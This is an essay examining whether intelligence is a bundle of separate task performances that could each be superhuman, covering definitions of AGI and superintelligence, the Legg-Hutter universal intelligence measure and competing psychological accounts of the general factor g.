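# Is intelligence a bundle of separate task performances, and can each be superhuman?

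## What it means to describe intelligence by tasks

People use the word "intelligence" for many abilities, such as doing arithmetic, following an argument, planning a journey and guessing what someone else is thinking. One way to make the word precise is to list such mental tasks and record how well a person, an animal or a machine does each one. On the bundle view, "intelligence" is shorthand for that list of results. This view has two main rivals. According to the general capacity view, one shared capacity underlies performance on most of the tasks. According to the learning view, intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new tasks, regardless of the skills it already has. The disagreement bears on whether a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human, is possible and on what it would have to be able to do.

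People who see intelligence as a bundle of task performances often infer that each performance could be superhuman. *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that mental abilities are related closely enough for "intelligence" to be a useful word. In the comments, one reader asked why there should be a superhuman version of everything, and whether that would include humour, motherliness or the ability to buy winning lottery tickets. Another replied that, to the extent that intelligence is a bundle of "performance at various cognitive tasks", the natural assumption is that something could do better than any human at each of them, and probably a lot better, since evolution is unlikely to have optimised people for any of them.

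That reply combines two claims. The first is about how to model intelligence. The commenter only supposes it ("to the extent that"), but adds that people in AI do think this way and that it is likely the most useful way to think. Usefulness seems the right test. A list of scores is a good description if it captures what one needs to predict, and a poor one if a single number, or a rate of learning, predicts the scores better than they predict each other. The second claim is about what is possible, which doesn't depend on how we describe intelligence. Whether anything could translate better than the best living translator depends on facts about translation. Nothing could surpass humans at noughts and crosses, because a careful child already plays perfectly.

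A person can hold either claim without the other. Alexander leans towards a general capacity and still expects machines that are smarter than humans in many ways, though perhaps not in every way. Someone else might accept the bundle view entirely and think that the best humans already perform close to the limit on many of the tasks.

### Tasks and performance

For the bundle view, a task must be a piece of cognitive work with a standard by which results can be better or worse. Without a standard, no performance can count as superhuman. The argument over humour in the same comment thread shows the confusion that results when the standard is left unstated. One reader worried that nobody would understand a superhuman joke, since it might depend on knowing Classical Chinese, aerodynamics and the statistics of American football kickers. Another answered that superhuman humour could just as well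 mean jokes that everybody in the room understands and enjoys. The two readers differ over the standard, not over what a machine could do. "Be funny" becomes a task once they settle on one standard, or two tasks if they keep both.

Performance is how good the results are by the standard, so whoever sets the standard has to decide what counts, including whether speed does. Another commenter on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that Excel is superhuman at arithmetic if one counts speed and accuracy, but a correct sum is correct however fast it arrives, so in another sense Excel adds no better than a careful person does. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for testing AI systems against people, treats speed as something to measure alongside correctness, because a system that fixes a software bug in one minute is worth more than one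 that takes six hours. The framework covers what a system accomplishes but not how, which is typical of task-based accounts and is one of the things that adherents of the learning view dislike about them.

"Narrow" and "general" describe how many tasks a system can do, not how well it does them. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, was superb at chess but extremely narrow. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, note that a self-driving car could not make a legal move if someone held a chessboard in front of its camera, and that no chess program could find its way to city hall. Google DeepMind's 2023 "Levels of AGI" scheme grades performance and generality separately for this reason, but it has only two grades of generality. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system at about human level across most cognitive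 tasks, though definitions differ.) Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to that yes-or-no treatment and proposed five levels instead, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts. The top level in their paper, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), is a system that can do the entire suite of human cognitive tasks.

### Better than which humans?

"Better than a human" means little unless we specify which human. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that people differ so much in upbringing, schooling and access to tools that performing "at the level of a human" has no well-defined reference point. The objection seems right about the phrase on its own, but it is much weaker against definitions that specify a population and a point within it, as several recent definitions do.

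The lowest bar in common use is the median adult. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind report, uses "AGI" for a system at roughly the human median on most cognitive tasks. For the comparison group, Burnell and colleagues would take a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education and give them the same tests as the machine, under the same conditions. The Levels of AGI scheme instead compares systems with *skilled* adults. Its thresholds are the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of that group, and its top level requires outperforming everyone. The choice of group greatly changes the bar, because the median adult cannot translate a page of Hungarian, while the median adult who has the skill may well do it for a living.

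Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, compare AI with a single well-educated adult and explicitly rule out the pooled knowledge and skills of all such adults. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, 2025). This definition does not specify which humans, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that it also leaves open which work qualifies and what "most" means.

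Higher up come experts. The forecasters behind AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) have a milestone for AI that is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Their next one is artificial superintelligence, or ASI, and for that they specify a margin: the gap between the machine and the best humans must be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. If the median professional scores 50 at something and the best person alive scores 80, the machine needs 140. (So the rule makes sense only on a scale that goes that high.)

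"Superhuman", in the strict sense, means better than the best human at the task. This is easy to check in chess, where tournaments and ratings have already identified the best players, but nobody has tried to find the best performers at most cognitive work. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the highest score in their human sample, but remark that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. The maximum also rises as the sample grows. If scores followed a normal curve even at the extremes, the best of a thousand people would score a little over three standard deviations above the mean, and the best of eight billion a little over six. A machine that beats everyone in the study may therefore still be far below the best person in the world.

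The highest bar is the performance of a large organised group. Genewein and colleagues reserve "ASI" for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and that takes perhaps a tenth of the time or less. They allow the experts only the technology of 2010. This keeps the human standard fixed, since people get better at tasks as their tools improve. At the extreme, a group of humans with no such limit could match any superintelligence by building one and asking it for the answer.

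### Three people and three tasks

The best human at one task is usually not the best human at another. Here are three people with invented scores out of 100.

| | Chess | Translation | Medical diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95 | 40 | 50 |
| Ben | 45 | 92 | 55 |
| Carla | 60 | 50 | 90 |
| **Best score at each task** | **95** | **92** | **90** |

Suppose a machine scores 80 on all three tasks. Its average is far above Ana's (62), Ben's (64) and Carla's (67), and it beats each of them on two tasks. But it isn't superhuman at any task, because someone scores higher on each one.

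A machine needs scores of only 96, 41 and 51 to outdo Ana at all three tasks. To be superhuman at all three, it needs 96, 93 and 91, because it has to beat the scores in the bottom row, and no one person has all three of those. The median is also misleading. A machine that scores 61, 51 and 56 is above the median of these three people at every task, yet it beats none of them at all three.

The invented scores exaggerate the gap between the bottom row and any real person, because people's abilities tend to rise together, and the more they do, the smaller the gap. Some gap would always remain, since a realistic list would have thousands of columns and many different top scorers. In Alexander's example, Einstein was better at physics and Beethoven at composing. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* similarly notes that no human has expert-level ability in every area,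 though a large collection of top experts would if they could be combined.

### Three claims about superhuman AI

With the table in view, it is easier to pull apart three claims that people often run together:

- (a) For each task, some system beats the best human.
- (b) One system beats the best human at every task.
- (c) One system beats human groups at whole projects.

Claim (a) allows a different system for each task, while claim (b) requires one system for all of them. A chess engine that scores 99 and can do nothing else, a translation program and a diagnostic program would together satisfy (a) for the table. To satisfy (b), a single machine would have to score 96, 93 and 91. Claim (b) implies (a), but not the reverse. Whether engineers could satisfy (b) by connecting the specialized programs is a separate question.

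Claim (c) changes both the opponent and what they compete at. If Ana, Ben and Carla work as a team and give each job to whoever does it best, they already match the bottom row. They can also do all three jobs at once and catch one another's mistakes. The competition is now over how well they run, say, a clinic for a year, which the table doesn't measure.

The commenter's inference is a modest version of (a): for each task, something *could* beat the best human. This could be true even if nobody ever builds such a thing, and it doesn't imply that one system could do everything. For some tasks, systems that beat the best human already exist. Genewein and colleagues cite AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but they don't count either as ASI because each is superhuman in only one domain. They also describe current AI models as superhuman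 in many respects and expect the first AGI, which is median-level by definition, to be superhuman on many tasks from the start.

### What Good and Bostrom defined

The idea of superintelligence goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in Chilson and Schwitzgebel). This is claim (b). "Any man" includes every champion and "all" includes every column, so the machine has to far surpass every entry in the bottom row. The definition doesn't require it to surpass groups of people.

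They matter for Good's next step, though. Good reasoned that designing machines is one of those intellectual activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. But people mostly design machines in teams. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, mentions that a new computer chip then took about 400 engineers to produce. A machine that outdoes any one of them does not necessarily outdo all 400 working together. To say that it does would be a claim of type (c), at least for this one project. Good's conclusion may still be right (one could run many copies of the machine, for instance), but it does not follow from the definition alone.

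The same early paper by Bostrom, the philosopher who later made the word "superintelligence" famous, defines it as an intellect that far outdoes "the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills, wisdom and scientific creativity. This is (b) again, with "practically" allowing for exceptions. Bostrom explicitly excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and in many fields they do much worse than one brain. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

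Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives the definition most people now quote: any mind that far outstrips "the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". It is looser than the earlier one. "Humans" could mean the best individuals or people in general, and "of interest" restricts the list to things that somebody, presumably a human, cares about. Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to that sort of restriction because it leaves out everything humans are very bad at, such as sensing electrical fields in water. The natural reading is still (b). The book also allows either side of the comparison to be a group. According to *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, one of the book's forms of superintelligence is a collective of smaller intellects, which does especially well at work that divides into parallel parts. And in a passage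 that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, Bostrom has the growing machine reach the human baseline first and match the combined intellect of all humanity only later.

So neither Good's definition nor Bostrom's requires (c), but the definition of ASI by Genewein and colleagues does. They deal with the conversation problem in a footnote, where they define the performance of a human "collective" as the best that a large group could achieve, whether through an optimally sized team or through its single best member. The machine is therefore compared with a team of hundreds at designing a chip, and with the best conversationalist alive at holding a conversation. On that reading, a system that beats human collectives at virtually everything also beats the best individual at virtually everything, so (c) implies (b), apart from the exceptions that "virtually" allows.

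## The view that intelligence is a bundle of task performances

Good and Bostrom define superintelligence by comparing machines with people across a list of activities. They leave open whether anything connects the activities, and on the bundle view nothing has to. On this view, once you have described how well a system translates, plans, diagnoses and so on, there is no further fact about how intelligent it is. The cost of living is similar, since statisticians compute it from the prices of rent, bread and bus fares, and it doesn't cause those prices. A commentary in The New Atlantis calls treating intelligence as a single thing inside the head "false reification".

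A practical attraction of the view is that anyone can observe performance. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) judge intelligence by performance alone. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for human in conversation by looking up every reply in an impossibly large table, apparently without any real intelligence. Legg and Hutter answer that if a machine can handle a huge range of problems, they don't care how it does so. They treat understanding and consciousness in the same way. If these affect performance somewhere, a broad enough set of tests will detect the effect, and if they don't, they don't matter to someone who wants to build powerful machines. This is a good answer for anyone who wants to know what a machine can do, but it won't satisfy people who use "intelligence" to mean the way a system gets its results.

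The view also makes sense of minds unlike ours. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on his website The Technium in 2017, that if intelligence were a single dimension, we should be able to rank animals as different as squirrels, octopuses, parrots and gorillas from least to most intelligent, and that nobody has evidence for such a ranking. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is dim in other ways. Kelly concedes that the animals might have some general intelligence that nobody has learned to measure. So his argument doesn't refute the idea of a single scale, but people who believe in one still need to show that it exists.

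On human intelligence, Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who held that people come prepared for various specific intellectual operations and have no all-purpose mechanism for processing information. The bundle view has weaker support for humans than for animals because, as The New Atlantis acknowledges, people who are good at some cognitive tasks tend to be good at others.

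### The weighting problem

Suppose machine A scores 90 at coding, 50 at translation and 10 at bookkeeping, while machine B scores 40, 60 and 70. If all three tasks count equally, B leads by 56.7 to 50. If coding has a weight of 0.6, translation 0.3 and bookkeeping 0.1, A leads by 70 to 49, though neither machine has changed. Less extreme weights can also reverse the order. If translation and bookkeeping have equal weights, A leads when coding counts for more than about 41 per cent of the total.

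Even with equal weights, the ranking depends on the scale the examiners use to mark each test. If they mark bookkeeping out of 50 instead of 100, A gets 5 and B gets 35, and A wins on average by 48.3 to 45. A forum post, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, raises a related problem with AI benchmarks. A higher score usually indicates a better system, but equal steps in score need not be equal steps in ability. The post compares AI systems to footballers, whose sprints can be timed but whose ability also includes vision, ball control and much else. There is no natural scale for how much better Zidane was than an ordinary professional.

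Kelly goes too far in concluding that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), gives the example of playing centre field in baseball. The position requires running, throwing, hitting and other skills, yet every major-league centre fielder is vastly better at it than the blogger, because they are all better at every component skill. When one system leads at every task, the weights don't matter, so a machine that scores 95, 65 and 75 beats both A and B. The weighting problem therefore undermines overall rankings of systems with mixed results, but not claim (b), that one system beats the best human at every task.

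Kelly has a separate reason to doubt that any machine will get that far. He argues that engineers can't optimise everything at once, so a mind that does everything must do each thing worse than a specialised agent would. That is plausible for machines built on the same budget, but it doesn't show that the generalist would be worse than people. Breadth also seems to have reduced performance less than Kelly expected. Genewein and colleagues list recent achievements of frontier models that include a proof about the equations of fluid flow, a port of a 500,000-line codebase to another programming language in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel.

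### The Legg-Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter tried to settle the weights on principle. They start from an informal definition of intelligence, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula for the "universal intelligence" Υ of an agent π:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate. Each term is the total reward V that the agent can expect in that environment, multiplied by a weight that shrinks as the environment's complexity K grows.

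An environment is anything that receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is right. Nearly any game, puzzle or test fits this format, so an environment is a task with its own standard of success. V covers the agent's whole run, including the early rounds when it is still learning which actions bring rewards. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time, but if they are heavily biased, a good agent will notice and change its guess. Legg and Hutter limit the rewards so that the total in any environment never exceeds 1.

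K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a long random string has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can print it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit environment has a weight of about one in a million. Perfect performance in the 20-bit environment therefore adds about a thousandth as much to the score as perfect performance in the 10-bit environment.

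Some unequal weighting is unavoidable, because there are infinitely many environments and equal weights would make the sum infinite. *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* (Hernández-Orallo, 2019) gives a deeper reason. If every possible output of every problem is equally likely, the "no free lunch" theorems apply, and no method can be better on average than any other, so general intelligence would be impossible. A method that does well because the world has a certain pattern does badly in all the possible worlds without that pattern.

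Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. An intelligent person asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. The weights reward agents that, on average, expect simple patterns. Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because chess is a fairly complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue earns almost no reward in any other environment. A crude program that keeps a table of which action earned reward after which observation scores higher, because it earns some reward in many simple environments. AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer could run, scores highest. It considers every computable environment, treats the simpler ones as more likely and plans perfectly on that basis.

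The preference for simplicity has critics. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that an agent's performance in environments of complexity up to 100 bits (about twelve characters of ordinary text) almost completely determines its score, although almost all environments are more complex than that. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. That appeal seems to stretch the principle. Occam's razor is advice about what to believe when the evidence fits more than one explanation, and it isn't obvious that tasks should count for more because they are simple, especially for people who already know a good deal about the world.

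The score also cannot be calculated exactly. Finding a short program for an environment shows only that K is at most that program's length. Proving that no shorter program would do requires knowing what all the shorter ones eventually print, but some of them run forever, and no general procedure can tell which. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", which makes it hard to build a practical test from it. Legg and Hutter had suggested testing agents on a large random sample of environments, but this gives only an estimate. The most precise version of the bundle view therefore loses some of the testability that made the view attractive.

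A worse difficulty is that the length of a program depends on the programming language (strictly, on a "reference machine"). Changing the language alters K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. But a 100-bit difference can change a weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. Legg and Hutter knew about the problem and expected it to be minor for highly intelligent machines, as long as the language was simple.

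Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how heavily the score depends on the choice of language. For any computable policy, however stupid, they construct a language that gives great weight to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows that policy, but never gives any reward once the agent departs from it. By choosing the language, one can bring any such policy as close as one likes to the maximum score, and AIXI as close as one likes to the minimum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective". Their languages are contrived, and the obvious fix is to require a natural one, but nobody had found a satisfactory account of which languages are natural. The 2026 report by Genewein and colleagues, which Legg and Hutter co-wrote, explicitly uses the score only as a guide to what happens as the class of tasks grows, not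 as a literal measure.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel start from almost the same definition: intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and it is more general the wider the range of goals and environments. But they reject any single overall score. Suppose someone sorts all cognitive work into types, weights each type, and penalizes gross incompetence at anything important. A system might score 3.56 on this "Model X", but they argue that there will always be a "Model Y" that is about as plausible and gives a very different result. They call their account nonlinear because it doesn't place all intelligent beings along one line.

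"Always" is too strong if one system leads at everything, because every sensible model will then rank it first. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess machines have narrower abilities than humans on almost any plausible metric. Their argument does rule out a complete ranking, in which every system is above, below or level with every other.

They expect AI to be "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns we don't see in people, sometimes within a single domain. Something is stranger the less it resembles us. An octopus is stranger than a dog, but it still needs to move about, find food and mate, while an AI system does not.

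This affects how one should interpret an AI's odd failures. Changes to a photograph that are too small for people to notice can make an image classifier mislabel it. In experiments published in 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that classifiers respond consistently to features of the image that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer this explanation to the conclusion, drawn by some critics, that classifiers never learn the concepts behind their labels. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody infers that they lack general intelligence. On this account, a bizarre mistake by itself shows little more than a blind spot. An AI's successes also need careful interpretation. Language models can beat the human average on IQ tests, but a test that indicates broader ability in people may not do so in a machine.

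This warning against reading too much into one example is sensible, but it can be taken too far. What we can learn from a failure depends on which other tasks rely on the same ability. A system that can't count reliably will also make mistakes in stocktaking and scheduling, so someone who sees it miscount learns something about those tasks too. If an AI's abilities rise and fall together, its odd failures are more informative than Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest.

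They also predict that people will probably keep some advantages over machines as long as the two have different architectures. Different architectures are a good reason to expect a machine's abilities to be uneven, but a weaker reason to expect its weakest abilities to fall below human level, because a machine could be much better at some tasks than others and still outperform the best human at every task.

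### Which tasks belong on the list

A reader of the centre-fielder post on CITP's blog said that we pretty much know the component skills of centre fielding, and asked whether we understand intelligence equally well. This doubt is the main objection to the bundle view. A list of cognitive tasks has no natural end, and there is no natural way to decide what counts as one task. Translation could be one task, one task for each pair of languages, or separate tasks for contracts and poems.

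How finely tasks are divided can change the result. Suppose the examiners of A and B split coding into writing, testing and debugging, and A still scores 90 on each while B scores 40. When coding was a single task, B won by 56.7 to 50. With equal weights over the five tasks, A wins by 66 to 50, because the split raises coding's share of the total weight from one third to three fifths.

Legg and Hutter discuss a proposal by Bringsjord and Schimanski that an agent is intelligent if it excels at all established tests of human intelligence. Bringsjord and Schimanski later added tests of artistic and literary creativity, mechanical ability, "and so on". Legg and Hutter object that this reopens the question of what to test. They instead include everything computable, but the resulting score cannot be calculated and depends on a choice of programming language.

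The best reply is to restrict the list to tasks that people care about. Statisticians similarly base the cost of living on what households buy. Genewein and colleagues consider limiting the Legg-Hutter score to tasks of "current and future human interest". One could give other tasks less weight or exclude them, but excluding them would invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal.

*The Relativity of AGI* objects that under such a restriction, "general" comes to mean only "competent within the set of tasks we chose". Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that the choice is anthropocentric. Both points are correct, but they matter little here, because asking whether machines could outdo people at everything people do already assumes a human yardstick. The same list would be a poor way to compare an octopus with a language model. It would also need a date, because people's interests change. Legg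 and Hutter recall that memory and mental arithmetic once counted as hallmarks of human intelligence. Both are now trivial for machines.

The restriction makes the list of tasks finite but doesn't settle how narrow each task should be, which matters even to claim (b), although that claim needs no weights. A machine might beat the best human translator on average and still lose to a particular poet at translating Hungarian verse. The more narrowly tasks are defined, the more chances there are for some human to win one. If every question counted as a task, a machine that was superhuman at every task could never miss a question that anyone alive would get right. Nobody means that by superintelligence, so people who predict machines that are superhuman at everything must have broader tasks in mind, perhaps about the size of a job or a school subject, but they seldom say which.

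## The view that one general capacity lies behind the tasks

On the general capacity view, a single capacity lies behind most mental work, so people who do well at some tasks nearly always do well at the rest. If so, it matters much less whether translation counts as one task or as hundreds. Scott Alexander defends a mild version of this view in a 2023 essay on Astral Codex Ten. He starts from a list of tasks, as proponents of the bundle view do, and then argues that people who do well at some of them tend to do well at the others.

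### Alexander's argument

Alexander sees ordinary concepts as bundles of useful correlations. Saying that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than somebody's grandmother means that he would beat her at lifting weights, wrestling, squeezing a grip meter and so on. Each of these claims can be divided endlessly into narrower ones, such as that his grip is stronger when tested in a certain way on a certain date. People can just say "stronger" because the narrower claims are nearly always true or false together. If arm strength had nothing to do with grip strength, and neither helped anyone win a fight, the word would be useless. Even so, if Tyson could outbox Arnold Schwarzenegger but Schwarzenegger could lift more, it would be a mistake to insist that one of them must be the stronger man.

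"Intelligence" works the same way. To call Einstein more intelligent than a toddler is to say that he is better at arithmetic, riddles, reading and much else. Alexander accepts this list of tasks as the meaning of the word, but he denies that the tasks are separate. His evidence is that verbal and maths scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test, correlate at 0.72, while the grip strengths of people's two hands correlate at 0.76. Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores go together on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means they show no tendency to rise or fall together and 1 means they rise in perfect step. Alexander therefore argues that "intelligence" is about as respectable a concept as "strength".

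A correlation of 0.72 still allows many exceptions. Squaring it gives 0.52, so maths scores account for about half of the variation in verbal scores. Alexander's example is Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, who scored 135 on an IQ test. Alexander thinks it is right to be amazed both that the best chess player on earth probably had a lower IQ than some professors at the local university, and that someone who stood out only for chess scored in the top one per cent on a general test.

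Alexander gives some mundane reasons why the scores go together. Good schooling, good health and a knack for taking tests all raise many scores at once, and none of them is a general mental capacity. He also points to biology, writing that about 70 per cent of the variation in adult IQ is genetic and that brain size correlates with intelligence, though only at about 0.2. He expects the pattern to hold between species too, with the number of neurons explaining most of the differences, apart from special instincts such as birds' navigation.

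The last part of Alexander's case comes from AI. He says that in the 2000s and 2010s, sophisticated researchers treated "intelligence" as a mirage. They expected linguists to improve language software and neuroscientists to design robot vision, one skill at a time. To them, believing in intelligence was like believing that a car is made of horsepower and that engineers can ignore the pistons. OpenAI instead trained one big network on a great deal of text, without any insights from linguistics as far as he knows, and got a system that used language almost perfectly. He connects this with the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that clever schemes for programming understanding into a machine do worse than giving a general learner more computing power and data.

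The frontier models' later achievements in mathematics, programming and computer security fit that story. But the bitter lesson is about how to build a capable system, not what the finished system is like inside. A school can teach both French and chemistry even though the two subjects have little in common. Likewise, a single learner trained on everything might end up with one general capacity or with thousands of separate skills.

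Alexander needs only the weaker conclusion, because he is trying to show that I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion" is a coherent idea. He imagines a box of steroids with a tight lid. Anyone strong enough to open it can become stronger still, and nobody needs a mystical theory of strength to understand this. If bigger learners are better at many things at once, chip design may be one of them, and better chips allow bigger learners. He says that whether this will happen is a separate question.

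### Spearman's discovery

The evidence that human abilities are positively correlated dates from 1904, when Spearman, in *General Intelligence*, compared schoolboys' results in very different subjects. He took boys' examination rankings in classics, French, English and mathematics at an English preparatory school and adjusted them for age. He also played the boys pairs of tones, asking which was higher, and obtained a ranking of their musical ability. All fifteen correlations among these six measures were positive, ranging from 0.40 to 0.83. The ability to tell tones apart correlated at 0.66 with classics but at only 0.40 with music.

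People who do better than average on one kind of mental test tend to do better than average on the others, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. Spearman's main results rest on just 22 boys, but according to *Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016), hundreds of studies have since found the same pattern, which makes it perhaps the most replicated result in psychology.

A general factor summarizes such a pattern with one number per subject, called its "loading". The loadings are chosen so that the product of any two is as close as possible to the correlation between those two subjects. For Spearman's data, suitable loadings are 0.95 for classics, 0.88 for French, 0.81 for English, 0.75 for mathematics, 0.68 for pitch and 0.65 for music.

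| Pair of subjects | Spearman's correlation | Product of the loadings |
|---|---|---|
| Classics and French | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Classics and music | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| English and mathematics | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Mathematics and pitch | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch and music | 0.40 | 0.44 |

Multiplying these six numbers in pairs gives fifteen products, each within about 0.06 of the correlation Spearman observed. This would be expected if each boy had a single hidden score, the subjects reflected it to different degrees, and nothing else connected the subjects. The hidden score is the general factor, or *g*. To estimate a boy's *g*, one averages his results, giving more weight to the subjects with high loadings.

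In larger sets of tests, some scores are more closely related than others. Vocabulary correlates more with reading comprehension than with rotating shapes in the mind, for example, so psychologists now usually place *g* above several narrower groups of abilities. *g* typically accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variation in scores, a large share for a single factor. It doesn't depend much on who writes the tests. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, cites research in which the general factors from independently constructed sets of tests correlated above 0.95, and notes that *g* strongly predicts educational attainment and job performance.

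None of this shows that *g* is a thing in the head. Kovacs and Conway point out that a general factor follows mathematically from the positive manifold. If all the correlations in a table are positive, one can extract a factor that correlates positively with every test, whatever produced the correlations. Finding *g* therefore adds no evidence beyond the correlations. Spearman concluded that the different abilities share "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". A single function would support the general capacity view, but a group of functions might fit the bundle view just as well.

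### Four explanations of the same correlations

The simplest explanation is a single cause. Spearman suggested a kind of mental energy, and later psychologists have proposed mental processing speed, working memory capacity (how much information one can hold in mind while using it), brain size and neural efficiency. Many of these seem to matter, but none is generally accepted as the single cause. One of the more promising candidates is the condition of the brain's white matter, the wiring between regions, but Kovacs and Conway report that it explains only 10 per cent of the variation in *g*.

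Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that test scores can all correlate positively without a single common cause. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021) describes his model, in which the mind has many small elements, or "bonds", and each test draws on a sample of them. Suppose there are 100 bonds, a person's strength in one tells you nothing about the others, and each test score is the sum of 60 bonds picked at random. Any two tests then share about 36 bonds, so their scores correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6, even though the bonds themselves are unrelated.

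Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, list three well-known weaknesses that critics have pointed out in Thomson's model. Some very narrow tests, which should use few bonds, have high loadings on *g*. Scores for repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly, although the two tasks look almost identical. And brain damage can destroy one ability and spare the rest, whereas damage to a shared pool of bonds should harm performance generally. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, reports that Thomson himself disavowed the model as a literal description of the mind, and thinks that on close inspection it merely restates Spearman's ideas. This is partly right, because in a modern version of the model people with more bonds have a greater overall capacity, but that capacity is a total of many bonds rather than a single cause.

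The third explanation is that abilities help one another grow. Van der Maas and colleagues compare them to the parts of a lake ecosystem. If lakes with cleaner water also had more fish and a greater variety of plants, biologists could extract a general factor for lakes. They wouldn't need an equivalent of mental energy to explain it, because the parts of an ecosystem affect one another. In children, better short-term memory helps with learning better strategies, which in turn make memory more efficient. Language and reasoning may support each other in a similar way.

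Their model gives each simulated person sixteen mental processes, each with its own limit K set by biology. A process grows until it reaches its limit plus whatever support it gets from the others:

final level of process i = K_i + M × (sum of the other fifteen final levels)

When M is 0.05, raising a single limit by 1 point raises that process by about 1.14 points and each of the other fifteen by about 0.19. Van der Maas and colleagues ran the model for 1,000 simulated people at a time. With unrelated limits and no mutual support, the correlations were close to zero. With no mutual support but limits that correlated at 0.5, as a single cause would make them, the final scores correlated at about 0.5. With unrelated limits and mutual support, the correlations were again close to 0.5, and a single general factor fitted the scores well, even though nothing in these simulated minds corresponds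 to *g*. One person scores well because of an exceptional memory, another because of language, and a third because none of their limits is particularly low.

The model also explains why test results in the first three years of life barely predict results at eighteen, since its processes start out unrelated and become connected as they grow. This also implies that the general factor should get stronger through childhood. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) looked for this trend in 5,200 people aged from two and a half to ninety. It found only a weak rise up to about the age of ten, and differences in how many tests each age group took may account for much or all of that rise. The result counts against mutual support as the full explanation, though the study had important limitations.

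In process overlap theory, Kovacs and Conway keep Thomson's idea of overlap but describe in more detail what overlaps. Mental tests use specialised processes, such as spatial or verbal ones, and executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions. All kinds of tests often need executive processes, but no single process is involved in every item on every test. Strength in one domain can't make up for weakness in another. If someone has a 50 per cent chance of managing the executive part of a puzzle and a 90 per cent chance of managing the spatial part, the chance of solving it is 45 per cent, and perfect spatial ability would raise it only to 50. The executive processes act as a bottleneck, so people who are weak in them do badly on all sorts of tests.

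If this is right, a high IQ is a result of doing well on the tests, not the reason for it. Kovacs and Conway (2019) say we should read IQ as an index of specific abilities, much as the cost of living is an index of prices. The theory is weakest on the executive processes. Conway and colleagues acknowledge that psychologists don't agree on what these processes are, how they relate to each other or how to measure them.

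### What could decide between them

More correlations of the same kind won't settle the matter. *Measuring mental capacity* compares an updated version of Thomson's model with Spearman's and finds that the two are statistically indistinguishable, although they imply radically different accounts of how the brain works. Likewise, someone who saw only the scores from the simulations of mutual support could not tell whether mutual support or a single cause had produced them.

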